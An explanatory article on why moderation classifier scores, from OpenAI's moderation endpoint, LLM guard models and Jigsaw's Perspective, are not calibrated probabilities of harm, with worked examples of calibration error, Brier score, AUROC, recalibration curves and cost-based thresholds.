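# Why moderation classifier scores are not calibrated probabilities of harm

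## What a classifier score is and when it counts as a probability

A moderation classifier is a program that takes in content, such as a forum comment, an image or a message to a chatbot, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for each kind of harmful content its makers have defined. Other software compares that number with a threshold and blocks the content, lets it through or sends it to a human reviewer. Online platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and AI chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the models' replies. Some classifiers are small networks built only for moderation. Others, called guard models, are language models, often fine-tuned for the purpose, that label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe.

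Whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the content is harmful depends on the classifier's track record, which the score alone doesn't show. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, it is also easy to misread as a 90% chance that the content will hurt somebody.

### From message to decision

Suppose a moderation classifier receives the message "I know where you live, so watch yourself." The network turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through its layers. The last layer outputs one number per category, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, and a larger one means that the input looks more like the training examples of that category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes a moderation model built at OpenAI that has eight small output networks on top of one shared language model, each producing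 one number for one category, such as hate or self-harm.

Suppose the logit for threats is 2.2. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns a logit of 0 into a score of 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 into 0.90. Akresi's *toxic comment moderator*, the model card of a small open classifier, describes a model that produces a logit for each of six kinds of toxic comment, applies a sigmoid to each, and uses a separate threshold for each label, tuned after training. Each category is scored separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the violence category is flagged.

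A guard model reaches its number by a slightly different route. It answers in words, and at the point where it is about to write "safe" or "unsafe" it has a logit for each of those words, along with one for every other token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, discard the others and apply the softmax function to the two that matter:

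p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

With two options, this is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Logits of 5.2 for "unsafe" and 3.0 for "safe" again give 0.90.

The software then compares the network's output with a threshold set by the operator. For the same output, it flags the message if the threshold is 0.8 and lets it pass if the threshold is 0.95.

None of the steps so far involves frequencies. The sigmoid would turn any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer doubles every logit before applying the sigmoid. The threatening message that scored 0.90 now scores 0.99. If the engineer halves the logits instead, it scores 0.75. Both changes keep the messages in the same order, and every message that was above 0.5 stays above it. But at most one of the three versions can match how often such messages turn out to be threats.

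Any frequency meaning the score has comes from training, which supplies it only in part. Networks of this kind commonly learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that this penalty is lowest, on average over the whole population, exactly when the outputs equal the true conditional probabilities. This is a reason to expect the scores to resemble probabilities, but a training set is finite. Once a large network labels nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower the penalty by making its logits more extreme. For example, raising the logit for a correctly labelled threat from 2.2 to 4.4 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.012. This need not improve the network's predictions on new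 messages. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but much too confident.

Large networks are not always poorly calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that some of the newest image models of that time were among the best calibrated. So one has to check each classifier against labelled data.

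### Checking scores against outcomes

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by the probability given. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%. Those forecasts were therefore a little low, which one day's weather could not have shown.

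For a classifier with score S and a label Y that is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, calibration means

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s that the classifier returns.

A classifier's scores count as probabilities of harm if, at every score, the share of messages that are harmful equals the score. For example, 70% of the messages that score 0.7 must be harmful. The table below shows ten invented messages, with scores from a classifier and labels from a human reader. The last column gives the squared difference between score and label.

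| Message | Score | Label | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.1444 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0064 |

No two messages share a score, so the definition can't be applied directly. The usual workaround is to sort the messages into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's mean score with its share of harmful messages.

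| Bin | Messages | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin counting in proportion to the messages in it:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.18

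A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. The horizontal axis shows each bin's mean score and the vertical axis shows the share of its messages that are harmful, so a calibrated classifier's points fall on the diagonal. The four points here, (0.10, 0), (0.30, 0), (0.66, 0.50) and (0.92, 0.75), all lie below the diagonal, which means that in every bin the scores overstate how often messages are harmful.

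The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of the last column of the first table, 1.674 / 10, or about 0.167, and lower is better. More than three quarters of the total comes from messages 3 and 5, the two harmless ones with high scores. (Silva Filho and colleagues add up the squared errors for both labels, as Brier did in 1950, which doubles the figure.)

Ten messages are far too few to judge a classifier by, and ECE is sensitive to binning even with more. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. Halving the bin width raises the ECE of the same nine predictions to about 0.18. An ECE reported without its binning scheme is therefore hard to compare with another.

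### Ranking is a separate property

A classifier can also be good at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. The ten messages form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875.

A classifier can have good calibration or good ranking without the other. Suppose a classifier returns 0.4 for every message. Four of the ten messages are harmful, so exactly 40% of the messages scored 0.4 are harmful and the ECE is zero. The classifier is still useless, because it gives harmful and harmless messages the same score. Now suppose somebody squares every score from the original classifier. Squaring preserves the order of numbers between 0 and 1, so the AUROC doesn't change even though the scores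 do. If the original scores were calibrated, a message that scored 0.7 would now score 0.49, but 70% of such messages would still be harmful.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE (five bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.875 | 0.18 | 0.167 |
| 0.4 for every message | 0.5 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Original, squared | 0.875 | 0.22 | 0.138 |

In the last row, squaring the scores made the ECE worse but the Brier score better. The original scores were too high throughout, so lowering them helped overall, especially for messages 3 and 5. But it also spread the messages out, leaving three bins with one message each, and a single-message bin nearly always has a large gap. With thousands of messages, this discrepancy would mostly disappear.

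A more lasting problem is that a constant classifier, which always predicts the base rate (the share of harmful inputs in the population), has an ECE of zero. Silva Filho et al. and Pavlovic both warn about this and suggest using measures like the Brier score alongside ECE. The Brier score reveals the problem because it has two components, which Silva Filho et al. call calibration loss and refinement loss. Refinement loss comes from giving the same score to messages with different labels. For the constant classifier, calibration loss is zero and refinement loss is 0.24, the entire Brier score.

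Published evaluations often measure only how well a classifier ranks content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the moderation model's area under the precision-recall curve for each of 13 categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Squaring all the model's scores would not change any of these figures, so they cannot show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability.

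### Confidence in the predicted label

Papers on guard models usually report a different version of ECE from the one above. This version, which follows Guo and colleagues, uses the classifier's confidence in the label it chose. With two labels, that confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Message 10, with a score of 0.08, becomes a "harmless" prediction with confidence 0.92. It goes into the same bin as message 2, a "harmful" prediction with confidence 0.94. The calculation then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, regardless of which label the classifier chose.

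Of the ten messages, six predictions now fall in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.91, and five of them are right. The other four have a mean confidence of 0.68, and three are right. The ECE is 0.08, less than half the 0.18 calculated when the same scores were compared with how often messages are harmful. It is lower because scores that overstate harm make "harmful" verdicts overconfident and "harmless" verdicts underconfident, and these errors offset each other when both kinds of verdict share a bin.

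Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an extreme example of this using patients and diseases, which also applies to moderation. Suppose half of all messages score 0.6, so the classifier calls them harmful with confidence 0.6, but only 20% of them are harmful. The other half score 0.4, so it calls them harmless with confidence 0.6, and all of them are harmless. Overall accuracy is 60%, which equals the confidence, so the ECE on predicted labels is zero. Yet the score overstates the rate of harm by 0.4 in both halves. Gupta and Ramdas propose computing the error separately for each predicted label, since anyone who receives a confidence also receives the label.

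These examples show that the different definitions of calibration are not equivalent, even with only two classes, once predictions of both labels share a bin. Silva Filho and colleagues write that the definitions are equivalent in the two-class case, but elsewhere in the same survey they note that the two versions of ECE differ on two-class problems.

The effect appears in measurements of real models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for moderation models, defines confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p and also splits the error by true label. Of the five models it ranked, OLMo-2-7B, a small open language model, had the lowest overall expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.127. On harmful items alone, its error was 0.310, and it missed 54% of them.

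### Where to put the threshold

One good reason to want calibrated scores is that they turn the choice of a threshold into arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful. Let a false alarm, meaning a harmless message blocked, cost F, and let a miss, meaning a harmful message allowed, cost M. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

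(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M

and solving for p gives

p ≥ F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of the threshold, which allows correct decisions to carry losses too. If only errors carry losses, the threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. It is 0.5 when they are equally bad and 0.8 when a false alarm is four times as bad.

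For dangerous content, the ratio goes the other way. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01, and the software should block even a message that is 98% likely to be harmless. Among 1,000 messages that each have a 2% chance of being harmful, blocking them all causes 980 false alarms on average. Allowing them all causes 20 misses on average, which are as bad as 1,980 false alarms. Elkan gives a more familiar example, in which a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

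The p in this rule is a probability, though, and a raw score can't simply replace it. Suppose the classifier returns 0.02 for those 1,000 messages but only 2 of them are harmful. The rule still blocks them, for a loss of 998, when allowing them would have meant a loss of 198. Errors in the other direction can be worse. Squaring a calibrated classifier's scores again leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.01 on the squared scores is a threshold of 0.1 on the original ones, so the software now allows messages with a 5% chance of being harmful. Per 1,000 such messages, the expected loss is 4,950, against 950 for blocking them.

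A classifier can have a low ECE and still be miscalibrated enough to reverse a decision. In the example with 2 harmful messages, the gap of 0.018 between score and frequency reverses the decision but would barely affect an ECE computed with bins of width 0.1. Checking calibration at scores near 0.01 also takes many labels, because a thousand messages with a true frequency of 1% contain about 10 harmful ones, give or take 3 by chance.

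An operator can avoid the problem by searching for the threshold that works best on labelled examples instead of using probabilities. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, an older kind whose scores tend to be far too extreme but in roughly the right order, and Akresi's tuned thresholds take a similar approach. The practice is sound, but Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the operator has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the mix of content change, while with calibrated probabilities the operator only has to redo the division.

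### Three questions to put to a score

Before treating any score as a probability, one should ask: the probability of what event, in what population, and given what information?

The event is normally that a human annotator, following a written policy, would put the content in the category. Markov and colleagues' policy counts the sentence "I will kill you" as violence, though they acknowledge that the same words may be unobjectionable in fiction. The war film frame that scored 0.86 for violence is a similar case. If that score were perfectly calibrated, 86% of images with the same score would depict violence as OpenAI defines it. Estimating how many of those images lead to someone getting hurt would instead require a stated outcome, a time span and records of whether the outcome occurred.

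Calibration on one stream of messages doesn't carry over to another, because the same score corresponds to a lower frequency of harm where harmful content is rarer. Developers have good reasons to train on a mixture that differs from ordinary traffic. When Markov and colleagues used the model's own scores to help pick examples for labelling, about 40% of the picks fell into at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen traffic. Scores that matched the frequency of harm in the first set would be far too high for the second.

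Of the three, the information a probability is based on is the easiest to overlook. Calibration describes all the inputs that share a score as a group, and the inputs in that group may have different probabilities when more is known about them. Silva Filho and colleagues give a toy data set in which six cases receive identical scores. One of the six belongs to the first class, so the calibrated probability of that class is 1/6 for each case. Given the input features, however, the probability is 1/2 for two of the cases and zero for the other four. Both answers are correct because they condition on different information. The same applies to the message about knowing where somebody lives. A classifier that receives only that line may be right to return 0.6, while a moderator who can see that the two people are brothers planning a surprise party may also be right to put the chance of a threat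 near zero.

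## Perspective: toxicity scores checked against human readers

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scores short texts from 0 to 1 on several attributes, the main one being toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it to measure abuse online.

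### What Jigsaw said the score meant

Jigsaw's documentation, which a developer quoted in a GitHub question, described the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute. In its example, a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic. Many researchers repeated this reading. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes 0.7 to mean 7 out of 10 people, and *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes 0.8 to mean around 80% of users.

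The way Jigsaw made its training labels gives this interpretation some support. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between 3 and 10 crowdworkers read each comment, and the label was the fraction who found it toxic. If 6 out of 10 did, the label was 0.6.

In Jigsaw's example, a score of 0.8 means that 80% of people would object to that particular comment. Calibration requires only that 80% of readers object on average across all comments scored 0.8. Everyone could object to half of those comments and only 60% of readers to the other half.

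Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, point out that Perspective scores do not reflect severity. An obvious but mild insult might deserve 0.95, while a serious threat in coded language might deserve 0.3 because few readers would recognise it. Perspective has a separate Severe Toxicity attribute, but its score is also a likelihood that readers would perceive that attribute.

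The score is even further from a probability of harm. Jigsaw's definition mentions people leaving a discussion, but nobody recorded whether anyone left, and the crowdworkers had to guess from comments shown without the surrounding conversation. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This result makes it doubtful that toxic comments generally drive people away, although leaving a platform isn't the same as leaving a discussion.

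### A thousand tweets to election candidates

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to 2,620 candidates in the 2017 UK general election and scored them all with Perspective. They then picked 1,000 for labelling, 50 from each of twenty score bands 0.05 wide. A random sample would have consisted mostly of low-scoring tweets, with too few near 0.7 or 0.9 to show much about how people judge tweets with those scores.

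Five annotators labelled every tweet without seeing its score. All had spent at least six weeks annotating hateful content for other projects and received two more weeks of training. Their only guidance on what counted as toxicity was Jigsaw's one-sentence definition. A tweet counted as toxic if at least three of the five marked it as such.

Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.899, but its scores were much too high as probabilities. Among tweets scoring around 0.7, the estimated probability of toxicity was about 0.2. Vidgen and colleagues repeated the test on a hate speech classifier built by Davidson and others, using another 1,000 tweets and five other annotators. That classifier had an AUROC of 0.745, and the estimated probability of hate never rose above 0.4, even at the highest scores.

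### Fitting the curve

The 0.2 comes from a recalibration curve, a function f that turns a raw score s into a probability f(s). Vidgen and colleagues fitted theirs in two ways.

Isotonic regression considers every curve that never falls as the score rises, and picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the labelled examples. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, contrast it with Platt scaling, which assumes that the curve is a smooth sigmoid. To compute the isotonic curve, one sorts the tweets by score and takes each label, 0 or 1, as a first guess at the probability. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the two go into a group and both take the group's average. This continues until nothing is out of order. Here are eight invented tweets:

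| Score | Label | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The tweet at 0.40 has label 1 and the next one has label 0, so both become 0.5. The tweet at 0.65 has label 0, which is lower than 0.5, so all three are averaged to one third. The tweets at 0.75 and 0.85 both become 0.5, the average of their labels. The resulting curve rises in steps, so it can give two tweets the same value but never reverses their order. The top step is based on a single tweet, whose score of 0.95 becomes a probability of 1, which is why the method needs many more labels than this.

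The other method fits a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, and treats the curve as uncertain. It starts from a prior that favours no spline strongly, then rates each candidate curve by its likelihood, which is the product of f(s) over the toxic tweets and 1 − f(s) over the others. Suppose ten tweets score about 0.7 and two of them are toxic. A curve that maps that score to 0.2 has a likelihood of 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0067, while one that leaves it at 0.7 has a likelihood of 0.7² × 0.3⁸, or about 0.00003. With only ten labels, the first curve's likelihood is already about 200 times the second's.

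The posterior is the probability of each curve given the labels. It is calculated by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1. There are too many possible curves to list, so Vidgen and colleagues used a program called Stan to draw a sample from the posterior. Where the sampled curves lie close together, the labels largely determine the curve. This happened at low Perspective scores, where the annotators had marked almost nothing as toxic. The curves were more spread out between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed more, so the figure of 0.2 at a score of 0.7 is rough. The isotonic staircase fell within the range of the sampled curves.

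To check the result, Vidgen and colleagues fitted a curve to 80% of the labelled tweets and tested it on the other 20%. The Brier score on those 200 or so tweets fell from 0.25 to 0.06. This is a big improvement, but the even sampling makes it bigger than it would be in practice. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the raw Brier score would be one third if no tweets were toxic. Low scores are far more common in ordinary traffic, so the raw Brier score would be lower there. A cruder fix would also have achieved much of the gain. If one in ten of the held-out tweets was toxic, returning 0.1 for every tweet would have given a Brier score of 0.09.

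### Adding up scores to count abuse

Vidgen and colleagues wanted calibrated scores mainly to measure abuse. If the probabilities are right, their sum is the expected number of toxic tweets. Fifty tweets that each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic should include about ten toxic ones. If Perspective scored each of those tweets at 0.7, the raw scores would add up to 35.

The many harmless tweets with low scores can distort the total even more. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received about 3,700 tweets, of which only ten scored above 0.7. If the other 3,690 averaged 0.1, they would add 369 toxic tweets to the total, although the annotators found almost none at the low end of the scale.

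Counting only the tweets above a threshold avoids this, but the result then depends on the threshold. Ten of the tweets Lewis received counted as toxic at a threshold of 0.7 and two at 0.8, and the threshold also affected when the abuse appeared to happen. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 and the recalibrated probabilities gave similar timelines.

Wu and Resnick measured the problem in a simulation where 20% of items were known to be in the positive class. Summing one strong classifier's raw scores gave an estimate of 39.7%, while summing recalibrated scores gave 20.4%. They then estimated what share of 2022 comments on news stories was toxic. Perspective's recalibrated scores gave 7.75% for Reddit, 9.39% for Twitter and 12.93% for YouTube, while its raw scores gave estimates far too high for all three.

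### Is the model wrong, or are the readers different?

The annotators in the UK study disagreed with one another. One marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, and another marked 103. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37. This disagreement raises the question of whether the results show a fault in Perspective or only reflect different people answering a different question.

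One possible cause of the mismatch is the majority vote. Jigsaw described its score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, but a majority vote reduces that share to a yes or no. Suppose that 60% of all readers find a comment toxic. A score of 0.6 is then right in Jigsaw's sense, but a vote among a large number of readers would almost always come out toxic, so the score would look too low. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) calls this a fundamental problem and proposes comparing a model's output with the whole distribution of human judgements on each item. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the expected calibration error but computes it against a label drawn at random from the annotators' judgements. For the comment above, that label would be "toxic" 60% of the time, so 0.6 would be the right score.

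The objection is sound, but Perspective's scores for the UK sample were too high to be shares of readers even when each annotator is counted separately, without a majority vote. The sample was spread evenly over the scores, so the average score was about 0.5. If the scores were shares of readers, the annotators should have marked about 500 tweets each on average. The annotator who marked the most tweets marked only 103.

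At a score of 0.7, the majority vote should have worked in Perspective's favour. If each reader independently has a 70% chance of finding a tweet toxic, at least three out of five will do so 84% of the time. Even if that chance varies from tweet to tweet, the vote comes out toxic at least 64% of the time as long as the average is 70%. The study's estimate was about 20%. The vote exaggerates the gap only at low scores. A tweet that a fifth of readers find toxic will get at least three votes out of five only 6% of the time.

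The choice of readers is a more serious concern. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) surveyed 17,280 people in the United States about comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Participants who called religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of rating a comment toxic as those who called it unimportant. The odds ratio was 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content and 0.78 for those who had only witnessed it. The British study's annotators had read hateful content for weeks, so they may have been harder to shock than most people.

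Going from a probability of 0.2 to 0.7 multiplies the odds by about nine, far more than any single trait in the survey could. But individuals differ more than those traits suggest. The most willing of the five annotators also had about nine times the odds of marking a tweet as the least willing, so other annotators could have produced a noticeably different curve. Still, Vidgen and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of the five, and all of them lay well below Perspective's scores.

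Other groups of readers also found fewer comments toxic than the scores would suggest if read as probabilities. Wu and Resnick had American crowdworkers label 3,460 comments, five workers to a comment, using Perspective's own definition. On all three platforms, the share of comments labeled toxic was again lower than the score across the whole range. In the American survey, 24% of comments scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 were rated toxic, as were 37% of those between 0.8 and 0.9 and about half of those above 0.9.

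The share of comments that count as toxic in the survey also depends on the threshold, and readers who agree about how unpleasant a comment is can still disagree about whether it is toxic. Participants rated comments on a five-step scale, and a comment counted as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". A little over a fifth of the comments met that threshold. If "slightly toxic" were enough, the figure would be 47%, not very far from the average Perspective score of roughly 0.56.

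Another likely cause is the mix of comments used to calibrate the scores. Jigsaw calibrated Perspective with isotonic regression, so *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text, treats the scores as probabilities. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Vidgen and colleagues understood the main aim to be keeping 0.8 useful as a cutoff across model versions. On most forums, far fewer than half of comments are toxic. If about 10% are, a score of 0.7 would correspond to a probability of about 0.2, even if the model worked exactly as intended.

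Some of the gap is still plain error. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though none of the survey's raters found it toxic. Of the 100 comments singled out in the survey paper as most overrated, 82% were profanity that readers didn't mind. Scores also vary with language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) compared scores for German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with scores for machine translations of them into English. The median was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. Translation may soften some insults, but Italian tweets showed almost no such difference.

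For the score of 0.7, the majority vote explains essentially none of the shortfall. We can't tell from the data exactly how much of the rest comes from the readers, the rarity of toxic tweets or the model's mistakes. Recalibrating on local labels corrects the average effect of all three at once. But it can't give "You are an idiot" a probability that holds for everybody, because a score of 0.5 may mean that most readers are unsure or that one group objects and another doesn't. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* acknowledges that even a full distribution of votes may hide distinct groups.

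### Unannounced updates and the end of the service

A recalibration curve is also valid for only one version of a model, and Perspective's users often didn't know which version they had. Wu and Resnick noticed that in May 2022 the service began returning much lower scores for many comments. They had to fit a second curve, which mapped each score to a higher probability than the first had. Hartmann and colleagues write that Jigsaw retrained the model without a changelog or any way for users to stay on an older version. Jigsaw posted some changes to an online group but said it couldn't announce every update there.

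In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how changes in Perspective's scores affected published results. *RealToxicityPrompts* counts a prompt as toxic if it scores above 0.5. When the data set came out in 2020, 21,744 prompts scored above that threshold, but in February 2023 only 11,676 did, with the same text. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd for toxicity, although its outputs were the same.

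Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter language models' training text, and 61 to evaluate language models or their inputs. The last two uses can reinforce each other's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, filtering removes that dialect from the training text, and a model that doesn't produce it then gets a better toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern such measuring tools themselves.

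Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets. The archive contains identifiers and scores, but not the texts. A researcher who can still obtain the texts and have people label them could fit a curve like the one from 2020, but it would apply only to the version of Perspective that produced the archived scores.

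## OpenAI and Google: what moderation services say their scores mean

Jigsaw gave Perspective's score a single meaning, the share of readers who would object. OpenAI first told developers not to treat its moderation scores as probabilities, then announced that the scores were calibrated, and now calls them the model's confidence. Google tells developers that its scores reflect likelihood and warns them not to rely on the scores' accuracy. Neither OpenAI nor Google reports in its documentation how often content with a given score turned out to be a violation.

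### Reading OpenAI's output

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free web service that takes text or an image from a developer's software and returns a set of labelled fields. OpenAI's guide shows the full output for a frame from a war film.

The field `flagged` is a single true or false for the whole input, which OpenAI defines as true if any category is flagged. Here it is true. The field `categories` has a true or false for each of 13 categories, and only violence is true. The field `category_scores` has the numbers, including 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and much lower scores such as 0.002 for threatening harassment and less than 0.000001 for hate. The field `category_applied_input_types` lists whether each score applies to the text, the image or both.

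OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds it uses to turn scores into flags. The endpoint doesn't return them, and they aren't in the guide or the information for developers that OpenAI released in June 2026. OpenAI's sample outputs and the results that developers post on its forum give some idea of where the thresholds lie.

| Model | Category | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older text-only model | Violence | 0.93 | No |
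| Older text-only model | Violence | 0.96 | Yes |
| Older text-only model | Threatening hate | 0.37 | Yes |
| Omni model (2024) | Violence | 0.35 | Yes |
| Omni model (2024) | Graphic violence | 0.38 | No |
| Omni model (2024) | Threatening harassment | 0.63 | Yes |

The rows for the older model come from a forum thread, *Moderations endpoint result is not flagged True as expected on high violation probability content*. A developer there had asked for a plan to hurt someone and couldn't understand why a violence score of 0.93 wasn't flagged. The most likely explanation is that each category has its own threshold, although one user suspected that the categories also interact. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services, including OpenAI's and Google's, with more than five million queries. They recommended, among other things, that providers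 give better guidance on setting thresholds.

A score of 0 can mean that the model didn't assess the category. Seven of the 13 categories, including sexual content involving minors, work only on text, and according to the guide an image sent without text gets 0 in all seven. In the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer posted an image's scores, with exact zeros in those seven categories, and wondered about having zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors. Such a rule would never block an image sent without text.

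An empty list in `category_applied_input_types` is a better sign than a score of 0 that a category wasn't assessed. The war film frame has empty lists for the text-only categories, including harassment, but its harassment score is 0.001.

### "Not probabilities", then "calibrated"

OpenAI launched the endpoint on 10 August 2022 (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Its early guide described the scores as raw outputs denoting the model's confidence that an input violates OpenAI's policy, and added, "The scores should not be interpreted as probabilities." A copy of that guide survives on a Chinese-language site under the title *适度*, and a reply in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on the forum of the online school DeepLearning.AI, quotes the same passage. The early guide also warned that policies relying on the scores might need recalibration as OpenAI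 upgraded the model, and the 2026 guide still includes that warning.

On 26 September 2024, OpenAI introduced the omni model, built on GPT-4o, and reversed its position on what the scores mean. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) lists "calibrated scores" among the improvements and says the scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. A version for the developer forum, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, adds that a threshold chosen for one model should work very similarly with later ones.

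This claim is definite, and a developer with enough labelled content could test it, but OpenAI published no calibration error or reliability diagram with it. In the announcement, OpenAI measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, the same ranking measure as in the June 2026 information.

The 2026 guide describes a score as "the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category" and doesn't mention probability or calibration. OpenAI hasn't retracted the earlier claim there, and the June 2026 document still names the September 2024 version as the endpoint's model, so the claim presumably covers the scores developers get today. But the warning about recalibration fits poorly with the promise that thresholds would carry over. If the scores were calibrated on a developer's traffic before and after an upgrade, a threshold calculated from how serious each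 kind of error is would not need to change.

The change in wording also changes the event that the score refers to. A frame from a war film certainly depicts violence, which is all the guide's definition of the category requires. Whether the frame violates a policy depends on the policy, and most film sites would allow it.

One forum user ran the same text through OpenAI's old moderation model and the new omni model. The old model gave it almost the same score for harassment (0.462) and graphic violence (0.464), while the omni model gave it 0.893 for harassment and 0.176 for graphic violence. A developer with a harassment cutoff of 0.5 would have allowed the text under the old model and blocked it under the new one. One text isn't enough to tell which model was better calibrated, but it shows that no single formula converts old scores into new ones across all categories.

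### What the model learned from

OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify the population in which the scores are supposed to match frequencies. Ordinary traffic would be the natural choice, but OpenAI doesn't train its moderation models on a simple random sample of it, because violations are too rare. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so a thousand random prompts would most likely contain neither.

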